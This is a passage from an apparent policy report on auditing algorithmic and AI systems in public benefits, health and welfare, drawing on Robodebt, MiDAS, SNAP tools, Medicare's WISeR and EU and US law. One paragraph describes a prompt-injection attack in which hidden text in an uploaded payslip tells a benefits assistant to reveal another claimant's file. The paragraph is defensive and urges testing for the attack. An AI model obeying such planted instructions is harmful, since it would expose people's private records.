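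Over-reliance, which researchers call automation bias, varies a lot with the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the public switched to an AI's wrong answer in 9% of trials, while cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups also showed the opposite fault, resisting the algorithm's advice at rates of around 45%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort. An agency creates this problem when it makes staff justify every override in writing, but not every agreement.

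Many of these studies may exaggerate the risk of automation bias among experienced officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts doing something close to their real job. An auditor therefore has to measure automation bias in each office, because it isn't safe to assume either that staff there accept whatever the computer says or that they always exercise judgement.

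### Failures that no model test would have caught

In some of the worst cases, the damage came from a rule, a data match or a demand that people prove their innocence, so the software could work exactly as designed and still harm people.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. If they couldn't produce old payslips to disprove this, the government demanded money back. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".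 The arithmetic was correct, but the law didn't allow the government to treat an average as proof of a debt.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to find fraud. When records from an employer and a claimant disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and treated silence as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. The agency later reviewed its decisions up to August 2015 and reversed about 85% of some 40,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. It reversed 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an employee was involved. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison is rough, but human involvement didn't make the findings reliable.

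In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, blames a system that treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit. The data protection authority found that the tax authority still held dual-nationality records on 1.4 million people in May 2018. A fairness test could have caught the system's use of nationality and income, but no test of the model would have caught the rule that made an accusation so ruinous. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the result an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

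In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. The records were incomplete. A family from Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin without their return being recorded. HMRC had compared travel data with payroll records during its pilot, but dropped this check to speed up the full scheme. It suspended payments before asking parents to prove that they still lived in the UK. Thousands were still eligible. HMRC apologised and brought back the payroll check.

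Investigating a hundred randomly chosen cases by hand before sending any letters would probably have exposed the averaging, the unread questionnaires and the missing return flights. Lawyers were needed to question both the Dutch repayment rule and Robodebt's legal basis. An audit of the whole decision should therefore examine what evidence justifies each action and who has to provide it.

### Compared with what?

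Defenders of these systems reasonably reply that unaided officials are also biased and inconsistent. Before Allegheny used a risk score, its screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that most of this gap remained when comparing children with the same likelihood of later maltreatment. To show that a tool made things worse, a critic has to compare its results with those of the process it replaced, because unequal results alone don't establish this.

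That comparison sometimes shows little difference. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) used a randomised trial to compare a judge alone, a judge with a risk score and the score alone. Giving the judge the score didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and using the score alone would have made them less accurate.

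Sometimes an algorithm does worse than the process it replaces. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which randomly gave its analysts lists of cases drawn up either by managers or by an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower among analysts with the algorithm's lists. Suggesting a completion date, a much simpler intervention, raised the share by about 4 points.

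Few agencies collect this kind of evidence. Barcelona's data, for instance, include no period without the platform. An agency can make the comparison in several affordable ways. It can calculate scores for old cases, as Allegheny did, or hide the score in a random share of new ones, as in Colorado. It has to plan this before the launch, because once every employee has seen scores for a few years, nobody knows how they would have decided without the scores.

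Error rates alone can still make a harmful new system look harmless. Before Robodebt, Australian officials followed up about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. At its height, the automated scheme sent about that many letters in a week. Even with the same error rate, the officials could not have harmed nearly as many people.

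## Testing systems bought from vendors, including general-purpose models

Public agencies buy most of their AI systems from private companies. An agency that wants to hide scores from some of its staff, or rerun old cases, can do so only if the product and the contract allow it, and it usually has to choose the product first. What it can find out for itself changes as the purchase goes on:

| Step | What the agency can test | What it takes on trust |
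|---|---|---|
| Before the tender | How often its present process gets decisions wrong | Nothing yet |
| Comparing bids | Each product's results on the same old cases | What data the vendor trained on, and how the product did elsewhere |
| Trial | Results on new cases, while staff decide without seeing them | That the trial version is the one it will receive |
| Routine use | How flagged and randomly chosen cases turn out | How the software ranks or scores people |
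| Update | The same cases again | That the vendor announces every change |

The agency has the most leverage while vendors are still competing. It can give every bidder the same 2,000 old cases, withhold the outcomes and compare the answers. A product trained on another agency's records may do badly on these cases, and the test lets the agency find out before it signs a contract.

KFF Health News' *How Shaq's Company Piggybacked Onto a $16M Medicaid Contract* describes how some American states hire companies without running their own competition, by using contracts that another state has already negotiated. Missouri used an Arizona contract to hire SteadyIQ, which checks benefit applicants' incomes, and later expanded the deal to $15.7 million over two years. New York used Utah's contract for "cloud solutions" to hire Deloitte to run an eligibility system for Medicaid, the public health insurance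 for people on low incomes. Deloitte's New York contract is now worth $1.2 billion. The practice is legal, and Missouri says it helps the state meet federal deadlines. A state that buys this way can still test the product before signing, but it has no rival bidder to turn to if the vendor refuses to allow testing.

### What vendors disclose about their products

Buyers often begin with the vendor's description. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form that the GovAI Coalition asks vendors to complete. The coalition is a group of more than 600 public bodies, mostly American state and local governments. The form has 23 open questions about a product's purpose, data, performance and oversight. The researchers scored 39 completed forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information) and interviewed nine people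 from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products are for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks on this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure. Vendors that gave a figure rarely described the test behind it. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and another counted a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time as performance.

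A buyer therefore couldn't learn from most of the forms how often the product was wrong. Even the better answers on data usually left out whom the records described. One vendor wrote that it had trained its tool for reviewing building permits on past project files from municipalities but didn't say which ones, so a small rural county couldn't tell whether any of them resembled it.

The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register. Vendors told the researchers that they use the forms to attract customers, but they also worried about competitors and legal risk. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, and some buyers didn't ask for more. One official said they had no interest in how the AI works, only in how it solves the problem.

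Vendors might disclose more in a private tender than on a public form, but companies that volunteer for such a register are probably more open than those that don't. These scores, like the ones Reuel and colleagues gave developers' reports, measure detail rather than accuracy. Kuehnert and her co-authors think the forms work best as the start of a conversation, and that agencies also need tests or outside evaluation. That seems right, because even an honest vendor can't know how its product will perform on an agency's cases until someone tests it on them.

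Barcelona's employment agency couldn't get such details even as a customer. The ranking logic of the platform it uses, TalentClue, is secret, so the agency doesn't know whether a search matches exact words, similar spellings or similar meanings. The matching method could matter a good deal in Spanish, where many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. If the platform matches exact words, an analyst who searches for *camarero* (waiter) may never see a woman who describes herself as a *camarera*. The vendor also withheld the results of any fairness tests it ran, Galdón-Clavell reports.

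The agency could check this without the vendor's help by adding pairs of invented profiles, identical except for the form of the job title, to a test copy of the database. It could then run ordinary searches and record which profiles come back. Because the testers would know which profiles to expect, they would notice any that were missing.

US federal rules have required vendors of certified health-records software to give hospitals details about how their decision-support tools work and how the vendors manage the risks. A rule published on 28 October 2026 removes both requirements, as well as the requirement that vendors submit plans for testing products in real use. It takes effect on 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Hospitals can still ask for the details in their contracts, but a small hospital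 has little bargaining power with a large vendor.

### Food-stamp tools and the federal penalty

States that run SNAP, the American food-stamp programme, are buying AI under severe financial pressure. The federal government now pays for all the benefits, but from October 2027 a state will have to pay 5% of them if its payment error rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if the rate is between 8% and 10%, and 15% if it is higher (WTOP News, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, 2026). The national rate was 10.6% in the 2025 fiscal year. It counts overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional (CBS News, *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*).

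Rebecca Plevin investigated the resulting purchases for the news organisation Proof News in *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*, and Blake summarises her findings in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Nevada spent about $1 million on SAS software that gives each case a risk score. West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. SAS reports that the software helped Nevada's caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months, and the state says nobody has wrongly lost benefits or had them delayed. Marketplace calls the systems states are buying "untested". Nevada at least has a reported result, but to show how well the software works, the state would also need to publish how many cases staff checked to find that money and how much the software missed.

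Michigan's figures are even harder to interpret. Its tool, MiCARA, looks for errors before staff approve a case. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), a senior official told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months, and that it had caught more than $150,000 of potential errors in about 1,500 case reads. That is about $100 per case read. In Blake's account, the $150,000 comes from all 17,500 reviews, which would be about $9 per review.

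The state could face a bill of $300 million and is spending $37.5 million to reduce its error rate, which was 9.89% in 2025, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. If $300 million is 10% of its benefits, Michigan pays out about $3 billion a year. To get below 8%, where its share would halve, it would have to avoid about $57 million of errors. At the March pace of 70,000 reviews a year, the tool would catch:

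- $0.6 million, if it finds $9 a case
- $7 million, if it finds $100 a case
- $84 million, if the $100 is a monthly amount and each error would otherwise have lasted a year

The published numbers are therefore consistent with the tool making little difference or with it being able to get the state below 8% by itself. They also refer to "potential" errors, and Michigan hasn't disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. The ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil rights group, has requested records about the tool. One of its lawyers told Michigan Public that the group wants to know whether the tool makes mistakes on complicated applications or on those from people whose first language isn't English.

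The error rates used to judge Florida's purchase cover months before the state signed the contract on 11 September, so they can't show whether the tool works. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) reports that the $4 million effort "appears to have had the opposite effect", because the average error rate rose from 14.49% through March to 14.61% through May.

Like DWP, states already investigate a random sample of cases to calculate the federal error rate. They could cheaply measure the software's detection rate and precision by running it on that sample. They could also check that an expensive product outperforms a simpler tool, such as the Kansas screening checklist included in a USDA Food and Nutrition Service study of tools that states use to pick out risky cases.

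States should also test refused applications. The government measures wrongful refusals of eligible people separately, so the main error rate leaves them out, as one of Blake's interviewees points out. If the software leads staff to demand more documents, some eligible families may give up. The state's error rate and its bill could then fall while those families go without food aid.

### Medicare's contractors and their share of the savings

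Medicare, the American public insurance for older and some disabled people, has hired companies to make decisions as well as supply software. Under a programme called WISeR, which began in January 2026, six technology companies review requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment in six states. Medicare regards these treatments, which include spinal steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators, as prone to waste or fraud. The companies may use AI, but a clinician must review every refusal.

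The federal agency in charge, CMS, pays the companies a share of what they save. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company that refuses a request can receive 25% of the treatment's average cost, after a discount for the share of claims that Medicare was already refusing. If the average cost is $2,000 and the discount is 3%, the company would receive $485 for refusing the treatment and nothing for approving it. CMS then multiplies the payment by 90%, 95% or 100%, depending on the company's quality score, so the worst score would cut the $485 to $436.50.

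A company loses the fee if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or if an appeal succeeds. But to appeal, the doctor must first provide the treatment and bill for it, at the risk of never being paid. If a company wrongly refused 100 such requests and doctors got 40 of the refusals overturned, it would keep the fees for the other 60, which would total $29,100 with the best quality score and $26,190 with the worst.

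CMS has stronger controls than the quality score. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says the agency will audit decisions against Medicare's coverage rules and can withhold payment or expel a company. The company must also bear the cost of reviewing repeated requests. CMS's actuary nevertheless warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme.

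In a research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett found that use of spinal steroid injections in the six states fell by 15.0% relative to other states in the first six months, and use of the other treatments that needed approval fell by 19.5% (HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). Use of treatments that didn't need approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so WISeR probably caused the fall. Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

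The public knows about the programme's early problems because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) published about 1,000 pages in September, including the contracts, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) released more in October. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies within three months of the launch. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit was three. In Arizona, the company had sent no letters. The companies that replied blamed a rushed start.

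A buyer will notice late letters without testing anything, because doctors complain about them. Wrong refusals are harder to see. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* says that CMS did question "denial patterns" at the company in Washington state, where 47% of decisions up to 30 March were approvals. That rate could mean that doctors there request a lot of wasteful treatment or that the company refuses a lot of necessary treatment.

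To find out, CMS could have independent clinicians review a random sample of approvals and refusals without seeing what the company decided. CMS can also learn more easily than a lender what happens to people who are refused, because Medicare keeps paying most of their other medical bills. Its records can show whether they later needed surgery, stronger painkillers or emergency care. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) describes plans to monitor outcomes of this kind and fund an independent evaluation. If CMS published the audit results for each company, patients would learn far more than they do from the approval rates.

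CMS's contractors also rely on other companies. Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program* reports that Zyter, the Arizona contractor, uses software from Palantir, and that this became public only when the records were released. A buyer can test a contractor's decisions without knowing every supplier behind them, but it needs to know when one of those suppliers makes a change.

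### Why a system card can't vouch for a benefits assistant

An agency that builds on a general-purpose model has the same problem with the model's developer. Suppose a city wants an assistant to answer benefit claimants' questions and chooses a frontier model with a long system card. The city can learn from the card how the model did in tests of hacking, dangerous chemistry and general reasoning, but not how often the assistant will give claimants correct advice.

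Many tests pose a clear question with one agreed answer, but a claimant's question may be unclear. She may write that her hours have changed and her son has moved back in, and ask whether she will "lose it". The best response may be to ask how old the son is. The rules are also local and easy to confuse. In Britain, someone with £18,000 in savings can't normally get Universal Credit but may still get Pension Credit. A model trained on text about many countries and years could easily mix up such limits.

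The city will probably connect the model to its own guidance. In this set-up, called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the guidance for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. An answer can then be wrong because the search picked the wrong page, the page was out of date or the model misread it. Maximus' *Accuracy Assistant helps states improve the accuracy of benefit issuance* advertises a tool that gives caseworkers instant guidance from a curated database of federal and state regulations. The tool's advice can't be more current than that database. The developer may also replace the underlying model several times a year, and an update that improves answers on average can make some worse.

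Britain's Government Digital Service set up an outside panel, which first met in March 2026, to advise on responsible use of AI. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, the panel's chair, Tennison (2026), writes that the output of large language models is hard to test even when they have authoritative documents to draw on, and especially hard when a public body has no set of questions with good, correct answers. A disclaimer telling users not to rely on a chatbot might be enough for a company, but people act on what the government tells them. The panel can't fill this gap in testing, because it advises projects and gives no assurance that they are behaving responsibly.

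### Building a test for the assistant

The city in the example can create such a collection by gathering real questions from calls, letters and online chats and removing the names. Two experienced advisers answer each question separately and note the rule they relied on, and a third settles any disagreement. If each answer takes 15 minutes, the two advisers need 400 hours in total for 800 questions, which costs about £12,000 at £30 an hour. Frequent disagreement between them would suggest that the guidance itself is unclear, a problem that a better model won't fix.

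The choice of questions matters as much as their number. In a random sample of 800, only 40 would come from a group that asks 5% of the questions. If the assistant got eight of those wrong, its true error rate for the group could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The city therefore tests 200 questions from each group, with these invented results:

| Type of claimant | Share of all questions | Questions tested | Wrong answers | Error rate |
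|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 60% | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Disabled people and carers | 20% | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Self-employed people | 15% | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| People who write in another language | 5% | 200 | 40 | 20% |

In the test, 88 of 800 answers (11%) are wrong. Weighting each group by its share of real questions gives an expected error rate of 6.8% in use. A city that published only the 6.8% would hide that the assistant is wrong five times as often for one group as for another.

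Some mistakes also do far more harm than others. If the assistant wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, they may lose months of payments and never find out. If it wrongly tells them that they do, they waste an afternoon on a form. The city can put a rough cost on each kind of mistake and use it to judge the next version of the model:

| Mistakes per 1,000 questions | Assumed cost of each | Current model | Updated model |
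|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible person told they don't qualify | £400 | 10 | 20 |
| Ineligible person told they qualify | £60 | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong deadline or documents | £100 | 30 | 20 |
| Needless referral to an adviser | £8 | 100 | 50 |
| Total cost | | £9,480 | £11,000 |

The updated model gives fewer wrong answers (50 per 1,000 instead of 68) and makes half as many needless referrals. It would still do more harm, because it wrongly discourages twice as many eligible people. Officials have to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, and they should publish those weights, since different ones could reverse the result.

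Before rejecting the update, staff should read the answers that changed. Each employee's question in the test represents three of every 1,000 questions in real use, so the ten extra discouraged people could come from only three or four answers. The city might need more questions of that type to be sure. It should also ask each question several times, because the same model can answer differently on different days. It should hide the questions from the vendor so nobody can tune the assistant to them. After the launch, it can add questions from real conversations and correct the answers whenever the rules change.

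### Child-welfare notes in Canada

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of this kind, built by researchers and staff at a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The agency worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long, so the team tried to track whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans, such as learning to resolve conflicts without violence. They had a language model, Llama 3.1, pick out the caseworkers' notes relevant to those goals, and checked its choices against a set of notes they had labelled by hand.

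The tools could help show where a case was progressing or had departed from its plan. But they failed to detect developments that take a social worker's judgement to recognise, which is where caseworkers would most want help. A test of only whether the model found relevant notes could have missed this failure and made the tools look useful.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and much better models are now available to agencies that, like this one, must keep sensitive records on their own computers. A newer model might well recognise more, although it can't recover what a caseworker noticed but never wrote down. Running the model locally also helps with testing, because the model changes only when the agency changes it.

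### What an agency can take from frontier testing

Frontier testing can still save an agency a lot of work, particularly on security. For example, a claimant could upload a payslip containing hidden text that instructs the assistant to reveal someone else's file. Few cities can afford the specialists who look for such weaknesses, but a developer or a government institute can test a model's resistance to these attacks once, on behalf of all customers. Outside tests of how often models invent facts or lose track of long documents can also help a city narrow its choice to two or three models before it pays for its own test.

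The city remains responsible for whatever it adds to the model. It decides which files the assistant can open and whether the assistant can change a claim or only answer questions. Someone at the city should try the payslip attack on the finished assistant, because a model that usually resists hidden instructions will sometimes follow one. If the assistant can open only the logged-in claimant's file, the attack can't expose anyone else's.

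## What the law requires, and from when

The EU and California already require frontier developers to assess their models. The comparable EU duties for decision-support systems start in December 2027. Many rules elsewhere are government policies that carry no fine. In the table, "provider" is the EU's term for whoever develops a system, which may be a vendor or the agency itself.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must assess | Who does the assessing | Published? | From | Penalty |
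|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier models** | | | | | | |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developer | Large-scale risks | Developer; the Commission may also test | No general duty | August 2025, enforced from 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Large developer | Catastrophic risks | Developer | Framework and summary of results | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
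| New York RAISE Act | Large developer | Catastrophic risks | Developer | Framework | January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developer | Catastrophic risks | Developer, plus an independent auditor from 2028 | Framework | January 2027 | Civil penalties |
| **Decision systems** | | | | | | |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Provider | Accuracy, bias, security | Usually the provider | Database entry | 2 December 2027 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
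| EU AI Act, impact assessment | Public bodies, lenders, some insurers | Risks to people's rights | Deployer | Summary, for most public authorities | 2 December 2027 | Set by each country |
| US federal policy | Federal agency | High-impact AI | Agency | Inventory entry | 3 April 2026 | Agency must stop using the AI |
| UK equality duty | Public body | Effects on protected groups | Public body | No fixed duty | 2011 | A court can quash the decision |
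| Canadian directive | Federal department | Effects on people, bias | Department, with peer review for riskier systems | Yes | April 2020 | Administrative only |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer | Selection rates by sex and race | Independent auditor | Summary | July 2023 | Up to $1,500 per violation |

### What the European Commission can demand from a developer

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers must evaluate these models using standardised, up-to-date methods. That duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

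The Commission's AI Office can test a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the model complies if the developer's documents don't settle this (European Commission's *Article 92*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Commission can demand, which may include the model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, and the developer may not impose limits that seriously impede the evaluation. Some outside testers now have less access than this, because they share a single capped connection to a model.

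The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, but it must consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but could cause practical problems, because specialists such as METR and Apollo Research work with developers.

A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

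The Commission may use these powers, but it doesn't have to. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The power to demand access could matter even if the Commission rarely uses it, because developers negotiating over access know that the Commission can demand it if they refuse.

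### Why the high-risk duties were late

The Act's "high-risk" list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets, keeps or must repay essential benefits. It also covers credit scoring and software that sorts job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records and state how accurate the systems are. Deployers will have to monitor the systems, assign trained people to oversee them and keep their logs.

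These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise the rules. The lawmakers argued that starting on time would have raised costs for little benefit.

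Critics of the delay included civil-society groups and the EU's data protection authorities, which asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. That would have been a better compromise, because an agency can describe whom its benefit model affects, and count how many people the model wrongly flagged, without a European technical standard. The delay postpones these tasks along with the harder engineering requirements, and rewards governments that were slow to appoint their own supervisors.

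### The 2030 date for systems already in use

Many of the systems that matter most to claimants are already running. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to existing high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the new starting date. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

| Example | When the high-risk duties apply |
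|---|---|
| New type of benefit model, first used in January 2028 | From first use |
| Benefit model in use since 2025, redesigned in 2028 | From the redesign |
| Benefit model in use since 2025, unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |
| Bank's credit model in use since 2025, unchanged | No date |

The new regulation kept the original Act's 2030 deadline for old public systems but increased the number that count as old, because systems launched between August 2026 and December 2027 now qualify. The exemption also covers a product's whole type and model. If a vendor sells a scoring product to one agency before December 2027, another agency could buy an identical copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged.

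A scoring model can get worse if it isn't retrained, because claimants and fraudsters change their behaviour. Whether retraining would end the exemption may depend on how much it changes the model. The Act already lets providers of systems that keep learning make some changes without a new assessment if they planned them in advance.

The Act may also not cover some systems at all. Software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI under the Act, so Robodebt's income averaging would probably have been exempt. An agency might argue that a model that only picks claims for checking doesn't decide anyone's eligibility. The Act exempts AI that does only preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people, which a fraud score normally does.

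### Most high-risk systems will be self-assessed

Before a provider can sell or use a high-risk system, it must complete a "conformity assessment" to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including benefits, credit and recruitment, the provider does this itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains which systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body:

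- Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need one unless the provider has fully applied the official standards or specifications.
- AI in regulated products follows the product's own rules. Much medical software therefore needs outside approval.
- Systems for all the other listed uses don't need one.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to those other uses later, but must consider whether there are enough assessors. That is a fair concern, given how few audits anyone has published. Requiring thousands of outside assessments at once might lead assessors to issue many certificates hastily.

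An agency that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, so it will check its own work under both sets of duties. An agency that buys a model will get accuracy figures from the vendor, but the Act doesn't clearly require the agency to measure how often the model is wrong about the agency's own claimants. As with the sepsis model, a vendor could report its figures honestly and still mislead a buyer.

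Under the Act, national authorities can demand documents, training data and, if necessary, source code. If the documents don't show whether a system broke the law, an equality body can ask for a technical test. This is the closest equivalent in EU law to the Commission's power over frontier models, but someone usually has to suspect a problem first, and the authority needs staff who can run the test.

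### What a fundamental-rights impact assessment contains

Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of listed high-risk system. Lenders that use credit scores and insurers that use AI to price life or health cover must do the same. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things it must contain:

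1. how the deployer will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect
4. what specific harm those people might suffer
5. how staff will oversee the system
6. what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

An agency that answered these six items carefully might well prevent some serious failures. If HMRC had asked in advance what would happen to a parent whose return flight was missing from the records, it might not have stopped the payments before checking. But none of the items requires a number. The Latin American child-protection agency could have fully described its model, its caseworkers and the risk of false alarms without learning that only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

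The deployer sends the result to the national authority on a standard form, but the authority doesn't have to approve it. The 2026 regulation lets deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already do, which saves work but could encourage copying. The Act's main list of fines for deployers doesn't cover this assessment, so each country has to decide how to punish an agency that skips it.

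The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires public authorities to enter a summary of their assessment's findings in an EU database. Private lenders don't have to register as deployers, so a bank can share its assessment only with its supervisor. Police and migration authorities register in a non-public section, and their entries omit the summary (European Commission's *Article 49*).

The database could still be the Act's most useful contribution to outside scrutiny, because nobody has a complete list of the AI systems now used in public services. Providers that decide their system is exempt from the high-risk rules must also register it, although the 2026 regulation removed the requirement to summarise their reasons. The European Commission's trial version, online in August 2026, contained 22 entries, some from organisations with names such as "TestPTS" and "six-seven".

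### Testing for bias is allowed, but not always required

Agencies often object that testing whether a model treats ethnic groups differently requires data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The 2026 regulation solves this problem by letting deployers use such data to find and correct bias if no other data will do. Under the regulation, this permission "does not create any obligation" for deployers to look for bias, and the duty to check for it falls on the provider.

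The conditions could make an auditor's work harder. The agency may not transfer the sensitive data to other parties or let them see it, and must delete the data after correcting the bias. An auditor may therefore have to ask the agency to run the analysis and share only the totals. The agency would be wise to keep those totals, because it may no longer have the data when someone wants to repeat the test.

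### The United States: a federal policy and several state laws

The American rules for federal agencies started earlier than the EU's but are easier to change, because they come from a White House budget office memo rather than an act of Congress. An earlier memo had told agencies to put precautions in place by 1 December 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 and gave agencies until 3 April 2026. The new memo dropped a separate requirement to assess and reduce discrimination, although agencies must still consider effects on civil rights.

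An agency that can't meet a requirement is supposed to stop using the AI. If enforced, that is a stronger sanction than most fines. But the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if meeting it would seriously impede important work. Agencies also decide for themselves which systems count as high-impact. The memo doesn't cover state-run systems, so it doesn't apply to the food-stamp tools in Nevada and Michigan.

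State legislators have done more about frontier models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to do so, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone furthest, with the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

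None of these laws would help someone wrongly flagged by a benefit model. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Robodebt's unlawful claims exceeded $1 billion, but the scheme would not have qualified because the law covers only certain kinds of harm from frontier models, such as help with weapons or loss of control.

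Colorado came closest to a general law on decision systems. Its 2024 act would have covered AI used in important decisions about loans, jobs, housing, health care and government services. Organisations using such systems would have had to assess their impact every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law gives people notice, an explanation of an adverse decision and a chance of human review, but drops the annual impact assessments.

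### Britain's duty on deployers

In Britain the law requires more of DWP than of Google. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition software. It found that the force had broken the law because it never tried to satisfy itself that the software wasn't biased by race or sex. The vendor had kept its training data secret, but the court held that this didn't excuse the force from its duty.

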